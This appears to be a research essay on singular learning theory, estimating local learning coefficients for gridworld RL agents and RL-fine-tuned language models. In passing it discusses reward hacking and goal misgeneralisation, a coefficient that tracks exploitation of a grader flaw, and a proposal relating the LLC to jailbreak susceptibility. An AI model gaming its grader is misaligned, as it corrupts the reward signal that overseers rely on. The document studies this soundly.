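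The coefficient estimates are not exact, and the formula leaves out terms that could matter at these sample sizes. Phase 2b would have a period of its own if the coefficient of phase 3 were above about 390. In one run of the follow-up study, the estimate was 475 at the start of phase 3 but fell afterwards, and the lowest coefficient in a region controls its posterior mass for large n.

The timing of the first transition also fits poorly. Elliott and colleagues found that the number of updates before phase 2b is close to

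−180 + 688α + 15/(1 − γ),

which explains 99% of the variation between settings. At α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98 this gives about 990 updates, or more than nine million rollouts. The scale matters less than the direction of the changes, since nobody knows how to convert rollouts in training into n.

Raising α from 0.4 to 0.6 increases the regret difference between phases 1 and 2b by about 21% at γ = 0.98. When the cheese is away from the walls, three cells up and three cells left of the mouse, the phase 1 policy reaches it only 31% of the time, while the phase 2b policy always does. In the corner episodes both policies reach the cheese, and the phase 2b policy is just faster. If the coefficients stay the same, a larger regret difference should make the transition happen earlier, but the fitted formula puts it 16% later.

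Raising γ from 0.98 to 0.99 at α = 0.5 lowers the regret difference by only about 7%, but the transition takes 82% longer. The changes in α and γ both reduce what phase 2b gains from the corner episodes alone, by about a third for α and somewhat more for γ. This suggests that the agents first learn from the corner episodes, and that the size of that early signal determines how long the transition takes. Gradients would then explain the timing without a posterior. The match is only rough, and a controlled test would have to vary the two kinds of gain separately.

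### What gradient descent has to do with a posterior

The REINFORCE update follows the gradient of the importance-weighted regret, so gradient descent and the posterior share an objective. But the posterior weighs every region of parameter space, while gradient descent reaches only the regions along one path.

Elliott and colleagues offer no theory of how the two are related. They instead use the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, from Chen and colleagues' work on supervised learning. It holds that when training jumps between two plateaus, there should be a matching transition in which the posterior shifts from one region to the other. Experiments on small autoencoders and on transformers have found jumps in which the LLC rises. On the numbers above, a posterior limited to phases 1 and 2b would have a matching transition, but one that could also reach phase 3 would not.

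In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) partly connect stochastic gradient descent to the Bayesian posterior for supervised learning. They model the late stage of training as diffusion through a porous material, in which the local learning coefficient describes the pores. Under their assumptions, the weights in a small region settle into a distribution proportional to exp(−loss/D), where D is an effective diffusion rate that depends on the local learning coefficient. This is a tempered Bayesian posterior, adjusted for the weights that training cannot easily reach.

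The result assumes large batches, a learning coefficient that is roughly constant in the region, and a steady state. These assumptions are most plausible within a plateau and least plausible during a transition. So the result could help explain why the LLC drifts down in phase 3, when the agent's policy is fixed and the data hardly change. It does not explain when an agent leaves phase 1, and its derivation covers neither policy-dependent data nor Adam, the optimiser used in the gridworld runs. Accessibility could explain why agents stay in phase 2b when phase 3 would already have the higher posterior probability. But if accessibility determines which phases appear, the coefficients explain less of the sequence.

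### General objections to singular learning theory

A low coefficient is a property of the parametrisation and need not mean that the function is simple in any ordinary sense, as the blended model of Lau and colleagues shows. The gridworld comparison partly avoids this problem, because all the agents share one architecture and the order of the estimates matches an intuitive order of complexity. But the estimates in phase 3 fall by more than half while the policy stays nearly the same, so each estimate measures one way of implementing the policy in weights. The complexity of the optimal policy therefore has no single value here unless one defines it as the lowest coefficient among all the weights that implement the policy.

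Another objection is that a preference for low coefficients does not explain why networks generalise well, because a simple solution need not be a good one. Elliott and colleagues accept this. At α = 0 both the corner-seeking policy and the cheese-seeking policy have zero regret, and training finds the corner-seeking one, which fails when the cheese moves. Even at α = 0.6, an agent whose training stopped in phase 2b would ignore cheese that was not on its way to the corner. Elliott and colleagues argue that training can favour a simpler policy whenever its advantage in complexity outweighs its extra regret, and that this may be a reason for goal misgeneralisation and reward hacking. The gridworld results show that the simpler policy appears first, but they cannot show that its lower coefficient is the reason, because the corner-seeking policy also earns reward in the most common kind of episode.

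A further objection is that the theory describes Bayesian learning with very large samples, and practical training meets neither condition. In response, Elliott and colleagues treat the posterior as an idealised model, derive qualitative predictions from it and test them in experiments. In the follow-up study they describe the gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent as a limitation inherited from supervised learning, with a track record of successful predictions that they "extend rather than resolve". This is a reasonable way to develop a tool, and the estimates at α = 0 and the removal of the streak states support using it to detect internal change. The claim that a trade-off between regret and complexity drives the transitions needs stronger evidence. One test would change the coefficient of a phase while keeping its regret and the size of the early gradients fixed, for example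 by altering the architecture, and check whether the transition moves in the predicted direction.

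## What an estimate on a fine-tuned language model can mean

Unlike the mouse in the gridworld, which learned everything from its reward, a language model starts reinforcement learning with weights that already predict text well. Developers adjust those weights in several stages, together called post-training. The stages use different losses, and the finished model is at a minimum of only some of those losses.

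### Which methods keep one loss

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the pipeline behind InstructGPT. Developers first fine-tuned a language model on example answers. They then used human preferences to train a reward model, a separate network that scores answers. Last, they trained the language model with PPO on a reward that combined the reward model's score with a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model.

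The first two stages are supervised learning. Fine-tuning minimises the negative log-likelihood of the example answers. A reward model typically turns the difference between two answers' scores into a probability that people prefer the first, and its loss is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices. Both data sets are fixed before training, so each loss depends only on the weights and Watanabe's theory applies without extension.

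The same is true of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *GRPO-RM* (2025) describes as a classification objective that avoids an explicit reward function. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ to the same prompt, the loss is

−log σ(c · [log(π_w(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π_w(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))]),

where σ turns any number into a probability, π_ref is the model before DPO, and c is a constant. The coefficient of this loss measures how precisely the weights must be set to rank the recorded pairs. It does not describe the answers that the model would write itself. If y⁺ and y⁻ both become half as likely, the loss stays the same.

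Even a fixed loss can lack a minimum. If 90% of people prefer y⁺, the loss for that pair is smallest when the number inside σ is log 9, about 2.2. If everyone prefers y⁺, the loss keeps falling as that number grows, so no finite weights minimise it. The regret of a softmax policy also has no minimum at finite weights.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that GRPO's updates resemble DPO's, since both lower the probability of worse answers. But DPO trains on fixed pairs of answers, while GRPO samples new answers to every question in each epoch. GRPO's batch loss is therefore a surrogate that changes with each update, and only the regret or a KL target stays the same throughout the run.

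| Method | Data behind the loss | Loss that stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | example answers | the training loss |
| Reward-model training | ranked pairs of answers | the training loss |
| DPO | ranked pairs of answers | the training loss |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | the model's own correct answers | the training loss, within one round |
| PPO or GRPO with a KL penalty | new answers at every update | the divergence from the KL target |
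| PPO or GRPO without a penalty | new answers at every update | the regret |

Even the last two losses stay fixed only while the reward is fixed. If developers retrain the reward model between rounds of PPO, both the regret and the KL target change.

### Four measurements on one checkpoint

For a single checkpoint from a reinforcement learning run, the measurement that takes the least compute uses the next-token loss on a fixed collection of text. This loss is low when the model gives high probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this loss to measure how each of the 16 attention heads in a 3-million-parameter transformer responds when the text shifts slightly, for example towards computer code or legal documents. They had trained the model on the same kind of text, so it was plausibly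 near a minimum of the loss.

On a checkpoint from reinforcement learning, this measurement could show whether training had made the model's general ability to predict text more fragile. It would show little about the trained task unless the collection contained similar text.

The self-imitation loss uses the checkpoint's own answers to a chosen set of prompts. The local learning coefficient of this loss measures how precisely the weights must be set for the model to keep answering the same way, including the wording. For example, "The result is 12" and "It equals 12" earn the same reward, but a policy that shifts from one phrase to the other has a higher self-imitation loss.

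The estimate also depends on how certain the model is. Suppose one score decides between two tokens, and the sampler uses the gridworld settings (nβ = 1,000 and γ = 200). The score adds about 0.28 to the estimate if the model gives each token a probability of 50%, but only about 0.02 if it gives one token 99%. The exact contribution is 1/2 in both cases. So if training makes a model more certain of its answers, the estimate can fall even when the exact coefficient stays the same.

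The regret on a set of tasks does not depend on how the model words its answers. Its local learning coefficient measures how precisely the weights must be set for the model to keep earning its reward. Estimating the coefficient does not require knowing the best achievable reward, R_max, because the estimator uses only the difference G(w) − G(w*), in which R_max cancels. But the coefficient depends on the grader as well as the tasks, so if the model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the grader, the coefficient measures how precisely the weights must be set to keep exploiting that flaw.

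The divergence from the KL target applies only if training used a KL penalty with a known reference and temperature. Its coefficient measures how precisely the weights must be set to reproduce the trade-off between reward and closeness to the reference. The researcher can evaluate the reverse KL on the model's own answers, since the constant log Z also cancels. The forward KL needs samples from the target, which are much harder to get. At a temperature of 0.05, rejection sampling from the reference would accept an answer whose reward is 1 below the maximum with a probability of about two in a billion.

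The detour problem shows how much the four can differ. Here the policy with p = q = 1/2 stands for the pretrained model, and its rollouts stand for the text collection. The table gives the exact coefficients for two trained policies, one trained with a KL penalty at T = 1 and one trained with no penalty.

| Loss | With the penalty (x ≈ 0.637, y ≈ 0.519) | Without it (x ≈ 0.577, y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
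| Next-token loss on the text collection | not a minimum | infinite loss |
| Self-imitation loss | 1 | 1 |
| Regret | not a minimum | 1/2 |
| Divergence from the KL target | 1 | no target |

The loss is infinite because the second policy never makes a mistake, while the text collection contains mistakes. A softmax policy would have a large but finite loss on the same text. Only the self-imitation loss gives a coefficient for both policies.

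### Why the text loss can give a negative estimate

Pretraining brings the weights close to a minimum of the text loss. Reinforcement learning then moves them towards higher reward, which need not keep the gradient of the text loss at zero. When the gradient is not zero, some nearby weights predict the text better, and a sampler that follows the gradient moves towards them, which makes the estimate negative.

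The text loss is about 1.118 for the policy trained with a penalty and 1.040 for the pretrained policy. With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 200, a perfect sampler would undo almost all of the reinforcement learning, moving nearly back to the pretrained policy at p = q = 1/2, and would return an estimate of about −77.

### Comparing a model before and after

To tell whether reinforcement learning made a model simpler or more complex, a researcher has to measure the checkpoints from before and after training with the same loss. At x ≈ 0.577, y = 0 in the detour problem, using the self-imitation loss before training and the regret after it would halve the measured complexity even if the weights had not changed.

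Elliott and colleagues could compare differently trained gridworld agents because all of them shared the same optimal policies. A pretrained language model and its fine-tuned version have nothing comparable in common. The pretrained model is near a minimum of the text loss but usually not of the regret. The fine-tuned model may be near a minimum of the regret but is probably no longer at one of the text loss. The self-imitation loss has a minimum at each checkpoint, but it is a different function for each checkpoint.

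A partial solution is to compare a candidate's token probabilities with those of the checkpoint under study at every position in a fixed set of texts. If two checkpoints are evaluated on the same texts, a difference between their estimates cannot come from one model having encountered more varied situations, though it can still come from one model being more certain than the other. Comparisons are safer between two checkpoints of similar reward from the same kind of run, because the same regret can be used for both.

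### Long answers and importance weights

In principle, the importance-weighted regret would let a researcher record answers once and reuse them for every candidate. For a language model, an answer's weight is a product of one factor per token. Given the preceding tokens, each factor averages 1, but its square averages more than 1.

Suppose the squared factor averages 1.01 at every token, which happens when the factor typically deviates from 1 by about 10%. These averages multiply along the answer, so the average squared weight is 2.7 over 100 tokens, 1.01^1000 or about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens, and a 44-digit number over 10,000 tokens. A common rule of thumb divides the number of rollouts by the average squared weight to find how many equally weighted rollouts would be as informative. By that rule, 21,000 recorded answers of 1,000 tokens would be about as informative as one equally weighted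 rollout.

To keep the average squared importance weight below 2, the typical deviation per token must stay under about 2.6% for answers of 1,000 tokens and under 0.8% for answers of 10,000. The regret does little to keep a sampler within these limits, because it doesn't penalise changes in wording that leave the reward the same. Such changes make the weights vary just as much as changes that affect the reward. The self-imitation loss does penalise them, but it doesn't need importance weights.

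### Fresh answers and noisy rewards

The alternative is to generate new answers at every SGLD step, as in the gridworld, which used 144 million episodes per checkpoint. At 1,000 tokens per answer, that many answers would total 144 billion tokens, and the weights would change after every batch. In their follow-up study, Elliott and colleagues observe that estimating the regret takes most of the compute for each sample, whereas a measurement based on the next-token loss needs little more than a forward pass.

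They suggest replacing the regret with something easier to compute, such as a learned value function or a token-by-token loss. But a value function assumes that a particular policy will finish each answer, so it misses joint effects, as the surrogate loss does. A token-by-token loss on recorded answers is a weighted likelihood, whose coefficient can differ from the regret's.

Rewards are also noisy. Suppose a checkpoint solves half of its tasks and the sampler explores policies that solve about one percentage point fewer. The reward for one answer is 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 250,000 answers from the sampled policies and 250,000 from the checkpoint, the standard error in the measured drop would be about 0.14 percentage points, or 14% of the drop. At 1,000 tokens per answer, measuring the drop would take 500 million tokens, not counting the answers used to compute gradients.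 Using the same prompts for both sets would reduce the error somewhat.

Because rewards are bounded, the estimate for this checkpoint cannot exceed 500 at nβ = 1,000. A regular model with a billion parameters would have a coefficient of 500 million. A language model's coefficient is presumably much lower, but nobody knows whether it is below 500. Raising nβ raises the limit, but it also multiplies the noise in every gradient step, so the sampler needs larger batches or smaller steps.

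The theory can still apply when the grader is noisy. Elliott and colleagues define the return using the expected reward for each action, so an answer that gets a lucky grade does not count as beating the optimum, provided that the researcher averages out the grading noise. This reasoning does not extend to an agent that uses tools or talks to people, because the responses of those tools and people vary by chance, as the lottery's payout did.

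### How tightly the sampler is tied to the checkpoint

At a checkpoint that is not a minimum, the localisation strength γ can determine the sign of the estimate. For example, if the loss has a slope of 0.1 in one direction and rises as u²/2 in each of 100 others, a perfect sampler at nβ = 1,000 returns about −55 for γ = 100, −8 for γ = 200 and +11 for γ = 400. The slope contributes −(nβ)² · 0.1²/γ, which shrinks in magnitude as γ grows, while the curved directions together contribute between 36 and 45 in all three cases.

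So a researcher who raised γ until the estimates became positive would get plausible numbers for a point that has no LLC. The size of the measured loss's gradient at the checkpoint would be useful to report alongside the estimate. The definition of γ also varies between papers. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) defines the penalty in the posterior as γ times the squared distance, whereas *Patterning* uses half of that, so the same γ can give different penalty strengths.

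### What researchers have measured so far

The best evidence that the estimator works on large networks is still the test on deep linear networks. Furman and Lau drew each network's weights at random and used the network itself to generate the data, so the measured point was guaranteed to be a minimum. On small ReLU networks set up in the same way, SGLD gave almost exactly the same estimates as a slower method that uses the full gradient, for data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples. Of the four measurements, only the self-imitation loss is likewise guaranteed to have its minimum at the measured point. These tests are much weaker evidence of accuracy at checkpoints that are not minima.

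Work on larger language models has mostly used the next-token loss. According to Elliott and colleagues, researchers have scaled susceptibilities to Pythia-1.4B, an openly available model with 1.4 billion parameters. These results concern pretrained models and ordinary text.

In the follow-up study, Elliott and colleagues propose extending susceptibilities to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method used to train InstructGPT. One would vary how often each prompt occurs or what reward its answers receive, instead of the start state, and measure how each component of the network responds. They report no experiment on a language model. They also suggest analysing the reward model, which looks like the easier place to begin because its training data set is fixed and the analysis would need no rollouts. They expect the trade-off between loss and complexity to matter most there, since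 preference data sets are small compared with pretraining data. Reward models that favour long answers or lists would fit this account.

Timaeus, the non-profit research group where several of these researchers work, has published models that would suit such a study. By July 2026 its Hugging Face page listed a Pythia model with about a billion parameters that, judging by its name, the group had trained with GRPO on a sentiment task. It also listed two 410-million-parameter models whose names suggest reinforcement learning, and a fine-tuned model and a reward model based on the 70-million-parameter Pythia. No published paper appears to use these checkpoints.

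The GRPO model's name includes "nostd" and "gs4", which probably mean that training did not divide by the standard deviation and used groups of 4 answers. If so, each answer's weight is its reward minus the group's mean. The answer's own reward enters that weight with a factor of 1 − 1/4, and the other three rewards do not affect the expected update because they are independent of the answer. The expected update is therefore 3/4 of the gradient of the expected reward. Unless training also included a KL penalty, the regret would then be the matching loss for that model, without the distortion that dividing by the standard deviation introduces.

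In *Singular learning theory for LLM interpretability and alignment*, Estan Ruiz proposes fine-tuning language models with different safety techniques and tracking the LLC during training. The goal is to see whether its path is related to how easily users can jailbreak the models, meaning trick them into ignoring their safety training. The proposal reports no results and does not specify which loss to measure. That choice would matter a great deal if one of the techniques were on-policy.

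No published work appears to report the LLC of a language model trained with reinforcement learning, under any of the four losses. We therefore don't know whether the text loss gives negative estimates on real checkpoints, how much the regret and self-imitation coefficients differ, or whether any of the coefficients predicts reward hacking or other unwanted behaviour. Apparently no one has shown that changing the coefficient changes the outcome of such training either. Wang and Murfet did something similar for supervised learning in *Patterning*. They trained transformers to classify bracket sequences, using training data that either of two algorithms could fit. Reweighting the examples to raise the coefficient of one algorithm shifted the share of models that learned each.

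The Timaeus checkpoints would make the first measurements practical if the sentiment task uses short answers. If the weight per token has a second moment of 1.01, the average squared weight over a 50-token answer is only about 1.6. A researcher could then use recorded answers instead of sampling new ones, and could compare both versions of the regret estimate on the same model.
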